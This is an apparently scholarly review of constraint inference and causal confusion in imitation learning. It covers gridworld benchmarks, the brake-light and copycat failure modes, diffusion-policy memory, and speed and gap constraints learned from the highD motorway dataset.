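A more recent experiment shows false constraints on tiles that demonstrators had ignored. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of expert on a 6-by-6 grid. One prefers grass and the other rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner received ten trajectories from each type, shuffled and unlabelled, and had to infer both the preferences and the shared constraints. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also marked several harmless tiles, including an ordinary one at the top right. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to limited coverage.

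The start and goal are in opposite corners, and a shortest route between them crosses 11 of the grid's 36 tiles. If each type of expert kept to one shortest route, at least 16 tiles would remain unvisited. The simulated experts varied their routes somewhat, so the actual number may have been smaller. Experts with different preferences cover more of the grid, but only the parts that appeal to at least one of them.

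The learner had data on which tiles were water and used terrain to infer the experts' preferences, but it inferred constraints one tile at a time. It therefore couldn't have learned any constraint about terrain, whether a false one or the true one, "no water".

### A matching policy with the wrong constraint

Liu and colleagues included four 7-by-7 grids in their 2022 benchmark to test how well algorithms recover the exact constraint. Each grid has a different pattern of forbidden tiles. An expert trained with the true constraint produced the demonstrations, and four algorithms were tested on inferring the constraint from them.

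Three of the four methods learned policies that matched the expert's well. One trains a classifier to separate expert trajectories from generated ones, another uses the maximum-entropy approach, and the third learns a probability distribution over constraints. Yet the learned constraint maps differed considerably from the true ones, and in most settings the learned set was too large. The maximum-entropy and distributional methods both include a term that discourages large constraint sets, but Liu and colleagues found that it had a limited effect.

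A learner can infer a bad constraint and still produce a good policy, because the policy depends little on tiles that the agent has no reason to visit. Suppose the best permitted route crosses 13 of the 49 tiles, and forbidding six of the others is enough to make it the best. The learner could also forbid any selection of the remaining 30 tiles, and the agent would still take the same route. That makes 2³⁰, or about a billion, constraint sets with identical behaviour on this map. A researcher can't tell these sets apart by comparing policies, or from demonstrations in which the expert always takes that route.

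An oversized constraint can score perfectly on both of the benchmark's standard measures as long as it leaves the best route open. The measures are the violation rate, which is the probability that a trajectory breaks the true constraint, and the reward that the agent collects before its first violation. Both evaluate the policy trained with the learned constraint, not the constraint itself. Liu and colleagues could see the excess on the grids by drawing the learned constraint next to the true one, but the benchmark's highway tasks have no such simple map.

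Some excess is justified in systems that can't stop or turn at once. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, such as those where it is too late to avoid hitting a tree, as well as the failure itself. This probably explains little of the excess on the 7-by-7 grids, where an agent next to a forbidden tile can usually step elsewhere.

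### Tests in new environments

Oversized constraints and wrong features should both be easier to detect when the environment changes. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the purpose of learning a constraint is to reuse it elsewhere, so testing in a changed environment is also more relevant. The errors such a test can detect depend on what changes. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned to avoid four cups and still avoided them when its starting points and goals moved. The cups stayed the same, so a constraint tied to one of their incidental properties would also have passed.

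Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, changed the environment much more between training and testing. Their method learns constraints that involve time and order, expressed as logical formulas. They tested it on continuous tasks rather than gridworlds, but one task resembles a gridworld with coloured tiles. In that task, an agent moves across a plane with red, green and blue regions. It must always avoid red, and must avoid blue until it has reached green. The learner received 20 demonstrations. The test environments were 1.5 times larger, with regions that differed in number, size and position.

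In one example, the true formula required the agent to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times and more than 0.25 from blue until it came within 0.08 of green. The learned formula had a slightly different structure and thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Trajectories that satisfied the learned formula broke the true constraint only 1.3% of the time. Across all four constraints tested, the average violation rate for such trajectories was 7.8%.

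Cho and colleagues looked at these trajectories separately because a violation can also come from the policy. When a gripper had to insert a peg into a tilted hole, 63.3% of all test trajectories broke the true constraint. They attribute this partly to policy training that trades the constraint against reward, and partly to a measure that counts an episode as failed if it has a single bad time step. The five comparison methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of test trajectories, except for one method on a wiping task.

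This is strong evidence that a learned constraint can work in a new setting, but weak evidence about whether a method can tell a hazard from an incidental feature. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same features, all related to the true constraint. In the coloured-region task, these included the distance and direction to the nearest region of each colour. The rule in this task is about red itself, so red isn't a sign of some other danger. The regions also changed position at random, so no other feature consistently appeared with a colour and could be mistaken for it. The learner still had to find the right distances and the right order. The comparison methods that learn constraints did badly mainly because they can't represent order, which could have happened even if they picked no wrong features.

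Supplying relevant features is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, since otherwise a method could do better just by having better inputs. But someone who already knows the true constraints has then chosen which features matter. An engineer with recordings of an unfamiliar task would have to make that choice without knowing the constraints, and would probably include several properties that occur alongside the danger but don't cause it.

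### A misleading feature planted on purpose

One gridworld study deliberately includes such features, but it concerns learned rewards. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built the six tasks of Confusing Minigrid. A network learns a reward from comparisons between recorded runs, and a reinforcement learning agent then trains on that reward.

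In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded runs go straight to the goal and end there, calm water predicts success, and the network may then reward the agent for standing still anywhere. The other three tasks use position or colour. In one, the agent has to fetch a key, and most keys in training are yellow while most other objects are not. At test time, keys and other objects can have any colour. In these three tasks, the misleading arrangement appears in 90% of training environments.

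The standard method often learned the wrong feature. In a water task that also contains lava, its average return over five runs was 8.70 (standard deviation 12.83), compared with 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97) for Chen and colleagues' method, which requests the most informative comparisons. They attribute such differences to how often a run ends up pursuing the misleading goal. The difference was much smaller for the yellow keys, at 10.60 against 11.52, and they describe the statistical evidence for their method's advantage as not particularly strong.

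The lava is a real hazard, with a reward of −1 for standing on it, but the misleading feature accompanies the goal. No published gridworld study seems to have attached an incidental feature to a hazard and then tested which of the two a constraint learner forbids, so the calculation with red and hot tiles has not been tested directly.

The results for rewards make the error plausible in neural constraint learners, which also train a network to distinguish two sets of trajectories by whatever differs between them. They don't show how common the error would be. Constraint learners have to generate their own examples of worse behaviour, which preference learners are given.

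## Causal confusion in imitation learning and what carries over to constraints

The research that named causal confusion studied behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate demonstrated actions. A cloned policy contains neither a reward nor a constraint, so applying these findings to constraint learners requires a further argument. A cloned policy also acts in the environment only after training, whereas most constraint learners train a policy there while still inferring the constraint.

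### A driver that waits for the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models predict the recorded actions accurately, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

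In the recordings, that rule is almost always right. A driver who stops for a pedestrian keeps the brake pedal down for many frames, and the light is already on in all but the first. When model A drives, no human presses the pedal in that first frame, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. The extra information makes the policy worse, which De Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

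They explain it with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The state at time t has n features, and the expert's action depends on an unknown subset of them, such as the pedestrian. The rest, such as the light, are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, together called Zₜ, influence all the present features. A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, and the light is on because the driver was already braking. Zₜ is therefore a confounder that affects the light directly and the expert's next action through the pedestrian, so the light and braking occur together. Once the cloned policy takes over, its own actions determine Zₜ, and the light no longer indicates what the expert would do.

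Statistical analysis of the recordings could not identify which features cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, after adding the previous action to the state. The previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707. A common test for causes measures how much information a feature adds once Zₜ is known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the previous action added 0.027. Taken literally, these near-zero values mean that none of the three is a cause, though the previous action comes closest. The test fails because the car's movement is deterministic, so Zₜ already fixes the car's present position and speed, and these two causes add almost no information.

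### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested cloned policies on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy's input included the previous action, as an extra number in the state for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen for the games. In the "original" version, they replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and the same network architecture.

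All the policies predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error. With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's actions better than the original policy but played the game worse.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately added the previous action in these tests. For evidence from a more natural setting, they cited *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), in which networks learned to imitate a driver in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each network received a camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's own past positions. Wang and colleagues trained on 2.5 million frames and tested each network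 ten times at each of eight new locations.

| Overhead view | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North up, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

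De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. "Perplexity" here is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, the network with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of 43%, compared with 37% without history. Yet it drove only about half as far before the game's own driver took over, which it did after the car had been stuck for 30 seconds.

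The results varied a lot between runs. The intervention rates have spreads of ±0.78 without history and ±1.79 with it, so the difference in that column alone is not conclusive, but the north-up view shows the same pattern. (The distances don't match the intervention rates, since 1.30 interventions per 100 m would mean one every 77 m. Averaging over runs may explain this, because a few runs with hardly any interventions can raise the average distance considerably.)

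Adding a road map to the direction-of-travel view also shortened the distance, to 218.94, but raised perplexity slightly, to 1.010. Extra information can therefore hurt performance even without the better prediction that would suggest causal confusion. Wang and colleagues attributed the result for history to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. The causal interpretation comes from de Haan and colleagues.

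### Choosing among 2ⁿ graphs

Each of the n features may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs. De Haan and colleagues first train a single network to act on any of them. At each training step, they draw a random string G of n zeros and ones, multiply each feature by its digit, and give the network both the result and G. After training, setting G produces a policy that uses only the features marked 1. With a pedestrian and a brake light as the features, there are four policies. One uses both features, two use one each, and one uses neither.

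The second step chooses among the policies by intervention. If an expert is available, the algorithm runs a mixture of the policies, collects the states they reach, and asks the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. For example, they would disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, because the pedestrian policy would brake and the light policy wouldn't. The algorithm then favours the graphs whose policies best match the expert's answers.

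If no expert is available, the algorithm picks a graph, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It repeats this, choosing graphs with higher rewards more often, then returns the most probable graph. To avoid scoring every graph separately, it fits one weight per feature by linear regression. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues compressed each screen to 30 numbers, which gave about a billion possible graphs but only 30 weights to fit.

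On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the right features, and the resulting policies came close to the original policies' reward within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policies matched an unconfounded policy that used the same compressed images, and on Enduro they improved on the confounded one. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

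The method also needs features that represent causes and nuisance variables separately. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries dropped from −140 to −165. They tested the method only in simplified settings and left realistic driving to future work.

### Causes or coverage

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that such policies fail but dispute the causal diagnosis. They found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the learner observes every variable. Given the whole state, the expert's action has the same probability whether the state arose naturally or somebody set it by hand. With unlimited data covering every state, plain cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the failures to feedback instead. If a policy brakes once by mistake,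 its next input lists "braking" as the previous action, so it brakes again and drifts into situations the expert rarely met.

Both accounts fit the brake-light example. Intervening on the pedestrian and the light together makes no difference, but intervening on the light alone does, since a driver wouldn't brake merely because someone had switched the light on. A learner could discover this from recordings with enough frames in which the light is on and the road is clear, or in which a pedestrian has just appeared and the light is still off. Ordinary recordings contain few of either, so the two rules fit almost equally well. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly distinguishes causal confusion, which it treats as a problem of observed nuisance variables whose causal role is unknown, from the problem of hidden confounders.

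Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis leads to a different remedy. If a cloned policy makes an error with probability ε at each step, its excess errors over T steps can grow as T²ε, because each error leads to unfamiliar states and further errors. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, T²ε is 10, whereas Tε is 0.1. They show that a learner can keep this growth proportional to Tε by using a simulator and the existing recordings, without consulting the expert again, provided the expert occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Most constraint learners already have recordings and a simulator, but this condition can fail for them because they're trying to learn about states the expert avoids.

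### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of causal confusion in which the policy repeats the expert's previous action. Its example is a car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. If the recording has 100 steps, a policy that always repeats the last action predicts 99 of them correctly, but when it drives the car, the car never moves off.

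They expect this when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the last action from its observations, for instance by comparing two frames. To test the idea, they cloned experts on six simulated control tasks, giving the policy two successive observations. They measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the prediction error for the cloned policy was about a third of the expert's, and on Humanoid it was about a fortieth. Some HalfCheetah policies never started moving. Even so, the second observation improved reward in five of the six tasks because it added information about speed.

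Their remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make this difficult. The second network also receives the next action, so training does not push the policy to discard information it needs to predict that action. Combined with a limit on how much information the features carry, this raised average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. De Haan and colleagues' method scored 145 there, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its need for cleanly separated features. The improvement on camera-image tasks was not yet significant.

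Newer robot policies don't always copy their past actions. Many are diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Older regression policies still relied on past actions more than the expert did, but in diffusion policies the link between past and present actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which is almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy. On average, this tripled the success rate of policies with a long memory.

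Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute part of the change to action chunking, in which the policy predicts many future actions at once. In a simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit password and keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. They tested how well the policy's internal features encoded this count. Errors were 7.2 times higher on the policy's own runs than on expert recordings when it predicted 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times higher when it predicted 50. A plausible reason is that repeating the last action predicts the next action well but not the next 50.

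Chunking left a gap, so Sobol Mark and colleagues tried training the policy's image encoder to report the correct number of buttons pressed. This improved accuracy on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is that the training data covers too few of the possible histories, which no extra training objective can fix. Their method gives the policy only a few key moments from the past, such as when a drawer opened. On four tasks with real robots, it succeeded in 53.6% of trials on average, compared with 31.8% for past-action prediction, 12.8% with the plain history and 14.4% with no history. One policy with the plain history sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty.

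Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about plain histories. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that a suitable architecture and enough data prevented most of the severe failures. On a version of the marshmallow task, 100 demonstrations were enough for a high success rate, whereas the plain-history policy of Sobol Mark and colleagues had succeeded 25% of the time. The robots, surroundings and architectures differed. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer, a type of network that largely failed in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison.

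Agarwal and colleagues also found that policies with a long memory usually failed at handling the object, not at remembering what to do. They suspect overfitting is the cause, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains failures of diffusion policies. In one of Sobol Mark and colleagues' tasks, the plain-history policy eventually caught up with their method as it got more data, so the misleading correlations in that task can't have been perfect.

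### The brake light in a constraint learner

No published experiment seems to have tested a constraint learner with a brake light, so the comparison below is a thought experiment with invented numbers. A recording has 100 time steps, and a pedestrian is ahead in 20 consecutive ones. The expert brakes in exactly those 20, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one step earlier. The nominal reward is for progress, so the learner's first policy never brakes. For simplicity, the pedestrian is also ahead in 20 of the 100 steps generated by that policy.

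| Situation | Expert's steps | First policy's steps | Expert's share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Light off | 80 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian ahead, light off | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian ahead, not braking | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

Each row shows what a simple classifier would learn if that situation were its only input. Its output is the expert's share of the steps, and the cost is one minus that share. "Light off" has a cost because the reward-seeking policy brakes less than the expert.

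On its own, this cost wouldn't last. A policy that avoided it would brake all the time, keeping the light on in nearly every step. The expert's share of light-on steps would then fall to about 0.17, and "light on" would become the more costly state. The alternation between policy and classifier pushes the policy back towards braking about as often as the expert.

A penalty on "pedestrian ahead, light off" is harder to remove. It separates the two sets of steps almost as well as the true rule, and the only evidence against it is the single step in which the expert has just begun to brake. In Scobee and Sastry's method, that step would eliminate the wrong rule, but a neural network may keep the rule despite it. The policy can turn the light on only by braking, so in training the wrong constraint still leads it to brake correctly for the pedestrian. The cloned driver, by contrast, waits for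 the light before braking.

Whether training exposes the mistake depends on what the policy can do in the environment. If the brake pedal allows light pressure, the policy gets the most reward by pressing it just enough to switch on the light while still driving towards the pedestrian. The demonstrations contain no fast approach to a pedestrian with the light on, so the network lowers its output for such states in the next round, and the constraint comes to depend less on the light and more on speed. But if the pedal can only be fully down or fully up, the policy never produces those states. Its behaviour matches the expert's, and training ends with the wrong constraint.

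The error then appears when the constraint is applied to a different car. If the car's light also comes on when the driver eases off the accelerator, a policy trained under the constraint would ease off and keep rolling. If the bulb is broken, no action near a pedestrian would satisfy the constraint, so the policy might avoid every street where people walk.

Practice in the environment should correct errors about features that result from the agent's own actions more readily than errors about features of its surroundings. A policy can vary how hard it brakes, for example, but it can't change the temperature of a tile. If every red tile on a map is hot, the agent will never walk over a cool red one, however long it trains.

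### Evidence from learners that practise

The closest test uses generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which alternates between training a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the policy's and training the policy with a reward that rises as its trajectories more closely resemble the expert's. Anwar and colleagues' constraint learner alternates in much the same way, but it also uses a nominal reward and produces a constraint as well as a policy. De Haan and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper with and without the previous action in the state. The training curves did not differ significantly, and they concluded that causal confusion was not an issue for GAIL. This agrees with the reasoning above, because the previous action results from the agent's own behaviour. However, this is only one task, and GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on it. On the Atari games,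 GAIL never did better than chance.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why practice helps against copying. In its simplest problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of five levers to pull, and only one is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, while the learner receives only noisy feedback after each pull.

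Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time and the feedback is wrong 10% of the time. An expert's pull multiplies the odds that the lever is the correct one, relative to any one of the others, by 36 (0.9 divided by 0.025). Negative feedback divides those odds by 9. A cloned policy picks its first lever at random but treats the pull as the expert's. Even after negative feedback, the odds on that lever are four times what they were, so the policy pulls it again. A learner that recognises the pull as its own leaves out the factor of 36, so negative feedback makes it less confident in the lever.

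In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the cloned policy could keep pulling its first lever for 2,000 steps, so it was right in only one episode in five. The learner that practised matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Their proofs cover imitation and assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes, which isn't always possible near a hazard.

In practice, adversarial imitation learning gives less protection against misleading surroundings. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used it to train robots from camera images and found that discriminators tend to associate irrelevant visual features with the expert. The resulting reward then contained little information about the task, and the policy performed poorly. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a similar danger,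 that the policy may settle in a part of the state space that doesn't correspond to meaningful behaviour. A constraint learner could have the same problem if its demonstrations came from a real camera and its policy's runs from a simulator, because the network could distinguish them by how the images look.

Reinforcement learning agents can make such mistakes even when the reward is correct. Chen and colleagues cite CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run right rather than to get the coin, and more training on the same levels provides no signal to correct this.

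Żołna and colleagues' policies already did badly in training, which also limits the claim that surviving errors appear on transfer. The claim applies better to errors that leave the training behaviour intact, as in CoinRun and in the car with the all-or-nothing pedal. For learned rewards, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if a policy trained on the learned reward performs poorly on transfer, when the starting states or the dynamics change. Pooling recordings from experts with different preferences under the single label "expert" is one source of such correlations.

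Only part of De Haan and colleagues' remedy would carry over to constraints. Trial runs work for cloned policies because the total reward shows which policy performs the task best. Choosing among candidate constraints by nominal reward, however, would select the weakest. On the earlier board with three routes, the shortest route crosses the hot tile, so trial runs would select no constraint. They could identify the right constraint only if the recorded reward included the damage, which the agent would first have to suffer. Expert queries avoid this problem. The candidate "red" forbids a cool red tile and the candidate "hot" allows it, so an expert who says the tile is safe to cross rules out "red" without anyone stepping on a hot tile.

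## Speed and gap constraints learned from highway data

Researchers cannot ask the drivers in a traffic recording why they slowed down or hung back, and the recording seldom shows the reason. Several groups have nevertheless tested constraint-learning methods on motorway traffic, and this section covers the evidence about learned constraints.

Most work on learning speed and gap constraints from highway data uses highD, a dataset that Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) present in *The highD Dataset*. They flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne, and their software traced every vehicle on a stretch of about 420 m. The 60 recordings come from six sites, last 16.5 hours in total and contain about 90,000 cars and 20,000 trucks. A typical vehicle is in view for 13.6 seconds. The drone flew high enough that drivers hardly notice it, so their behaviour should be natural. The trajectories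 give positions, speeds and lanes but not the driver's view, so they cannot be used to test whether a learner would mistake a visual feature for a danger.

### Rules imposed on simulated drivers

Liu and colleagues built the two motorway tasks of their 2022 benchmark from highD. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. An agent takes over one car in a randomly chosen scenario, while the other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories. The agent must reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. It observes 76 features, such as its speed and its distances to nearby vehicles. In one task the true constraint is a speed of at most 40 m/s (144 km/h), and in the other it is a distance of at least 20 m from other cars.

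The demonstrations come from an agent trained with the true constraint, and human drivers supply only the surrounding traffic. The benchmark's standard procedure leaves out any run in which the agent broke the constraint. Liu and colleagues explain that nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey, so a constraint learned from them could not be checked. Liu and colleagues also describe the task as learning constraints from human drivers' trajectories, so the actual source of the demonstrations is easy to miss.

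They chose the thresholds by trial and error. Speed limits of 30 or 35 m/s would have been closer to ordinary ones, but many recorded cars were already going faster when the scenario began, so the agent would have started in violation. They also tried minimum distances of 40 m and 60 m. The 60 m minimum matches the common two-second rule at highD's average speed of about 30 m/s, but agents given either minimum often drove off the road to keep their distance. The 20 m they chose is a gap of only two-thirds of a second at that speed. The imposed constraints are convenient for comparing algorithms but are not rules for safe driving.

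| Method | Speed: violation rate | Speed: reward | Distance: violation rate | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (based on GAIL) | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The adversarial method adds its learned penalties directly to the reward. It had the lowest violation rates in both tasks, but it also earned by far the least reward and left the road much more often than the other methods. Leaving the road can lower the violation rates, because a car that has run into a ditch is no longer speeding or tailgating.

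### Why violation rates miss spurious constraints

A spurious constraint need not raise the violation rate, because a policy breaks no rule by avoiding something harmless.

In a hypothetical example, an unconstrained agent exceeds 40 m/s in 40 of 100 runs, always while overtaking in the left lane. The demonstrator drives more slowly and hardly ever needs that lane. A learner might therefore forbid speeds above 40 m/s, speeds above 25 m/s, or use of the left lane. A policy that obeys any one of these constraints has a violation rate of zero, but the second is needlessly strict and the third concerns the wrong feature. The lane ban would fail on an empty road, where a car can reach 45 m/s in the right lane, but a test on similar traffic would not reveal this.

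The benchmark's other measure, the reward collected before the first violation, should fall if the agent can no longer overtake. But for every method except the adversarial one, the average reward lies between −1 and 5 with a standard deviation of about 11, so only a severe loss would stand out. When Liu and colleagues imposed both constraints at once, reward dropped significantly while the violation rates stayed about the same. A policy can therefore become much less useful without a visible change in its violation rate.

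High violation rates are ambiguous too, since a policy may violate a correct constraint. A few scenarios may also start above 40 m/s, which would make some violations unavoidable.

Researchers could still use the benchmark to look for spurious constraints, because its demonstrator obeys only the imposed rule. Any cost the network attached to a particular lane at a permitted speed and distance would therefore be spurious. Liu and colleagues plot learned costs against single features, but only for simulated robots and only for the feature the true constraint depends on.

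### A gap learned from real drivers

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) used real drivers as demonstrators in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. They took about 100 highD trajectories from a single scenario. They did not know the true constraint and aimed for one that relates a driver's speed to the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Like the neural learners described earlier, their method alternates between training a policy and adjusting the constraint. Each adjustment assigns the highest possible cost to the policies found so far while keeping the recorded drivers' average cost within a small budget. The constraint network's only inputs are the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. They compared their method with the neural one from Malik, Anwar and colleagues' *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and with another based on GAIL.

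| Speed | Gap learned by Gaurav and colleagues' method | Gap learned by the other two | Two-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 60–80 m | 60–80 m | 40 m |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 125–150 m | 160–180 m | 80 m |

In the results from all three methods, the required gap grows with speed and equals roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds of travel. Gaurav and colleagues measure from the centre of one vehicle to the centre of the next, which adds about 4.5 m to the gap between two ordinary cars but explains little of the difference from the two-second rule.

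The direction of the result is plausible, since a faster car travels further before its driver can react, but the learned minimum gap seems too large to be a rule that German drivers follow. Krajewski and colleagues recorded 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, or about 6,700 an hour in both directions. The motorways have two or three lanes each way, so each lane carried an average of 1,100 to 1,700 vehicles an hour, or one every 2.2 to 3.2 seconds. The average gap in the whole dataset is therefore close to the learned minimum or below it. Most gaps are probably shorter than the average, because a few very long ones raise it.

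Perhaps the chosen scenario had unusually light traffic. Its drivers would then have kept more than three seconds apart because few other cars were around, and the learner would have mistaken this for caution. If the traffic was typical, the constraint forbids much ordinary driving. In both cases the learner has the right feature but probably the wrong threshold. Recordings from busier stretches should correct the threshold if the drivers there still obey the true constraint.

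### Gaps that other cars fill

The two comparison methods also assigned a high cost to some very long gaps. A driver 200 m behind the next car is in no danger from it, so this part of the constraint may well be spurious. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that these methods lack an explicit way to keep costs low on the recorded drivers' behaviour.

That explains how the cost could persist but not how it arises. It probably arises because recorded drivers seldom leave such gaps, for reasons other than safety. A driver with a clear road ahead usually speeds up, and on a busy motorway another car may move into the space. The evidence for the second reason is indirect. Krajewski and colleagues extracted 850 cases in which a vehicle cut in from the right, but they don't report how quickly gaps of a given length fill. The vehicles they recorded changed lanes about once every 4 km, while the camera covered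 only 420 m, so most gaps would have filled outside its view.

The camera's limited view makes long gaps even rarer in the data. A driver 200 m behind another car is visible together with it for only 220 m of the 420 m stretch, compared with 360 m for a driver 60 m behind. If the simulated road has the same length, the limited view affects the policy as well as the drivers, so it shouldn't create a spurious constraint by itself, but it leaves less evidence against one.

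A learner could turn this rarity into a prohibition, as in this example, again with invented numbers. In the first round, the policy drives too close to the car ahead, and the learner assigns short gaps a high cost. In the next, the policy spends 40% of its time more than 150 m behind, whereas the recorded drivers spend 5% of theirs there. A classifier trained on equally many steps from both would give such a step a probability of 5/45, or 11%, of coming from a driver. If the learner uses one minus this probability as the cost, as in the brake-light example, the cost of a long gap is 0.89. Further rounds would push the policy towards the drivers' usual gaps, whether or not long gaps are dangerous.

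The budget used by Gaurav and colleagues limits this effect. For highD, they capped the drivers' average discounted cost at 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, the weights over several hundred steps add up to nearly 100, so a driver's cost can average only about 0.001 per step. If drivers spent 5% of their steps at long gaps, the cost there could be at most about 0.02. If they spent only one step in a thousand there, it could reach 1, the highest value the network can output. (The calculation assumes that long gaps are spread evenly over each run and that training meets the budget, which it does only approximately.) The method therefore limits the cost assigned to harmless behaviour that appears often enough in the recordings, but not to behaviour that traffic almost always prevents.

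A constraint against long gaps could be dangerous, because a car following it has to accelerate when the car ahead does, even in fog. The highD recordings wouldn't expose this problem, because Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. Recordings from quiet roads at night would be more useful, since no other cars would be there to fill the gap, although drivers might still speed up to close it.

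Another constraint in the paper probably reflects how Gaurav and colleagues selected their demonstrations. They chose about 1,000 trajectories from exiD, another dataset of German motorway traffic, in which a car changes lanes with no other vehicle around it. Their method learned to forbid sideways movement away from the target lane, which they consider reasonable. But every selected car was, by definition, moving to its target lane. A driver who drifted the other way within the road would usually have been safe with nobody nearby, but the selection would have excluded that driver.

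### Trucks, crowding and speed limits

Drivers choose their speeds and gaps for many reasons that a network with two inputs can't distinguish.

| Possible reason | Does highD record it? | Can a network that receives only speed and gap identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's vehicle or the one ahead is a truck | Yes, as vehicle class and dimensions | No |
| The road is crowded | Yes, through the positions of all vehicles in view | No |
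| The lane has a speed limit | Yes, for each lane | No |
| The road is wet or dark | No, since all recordings are from fair weather in daytime | No |

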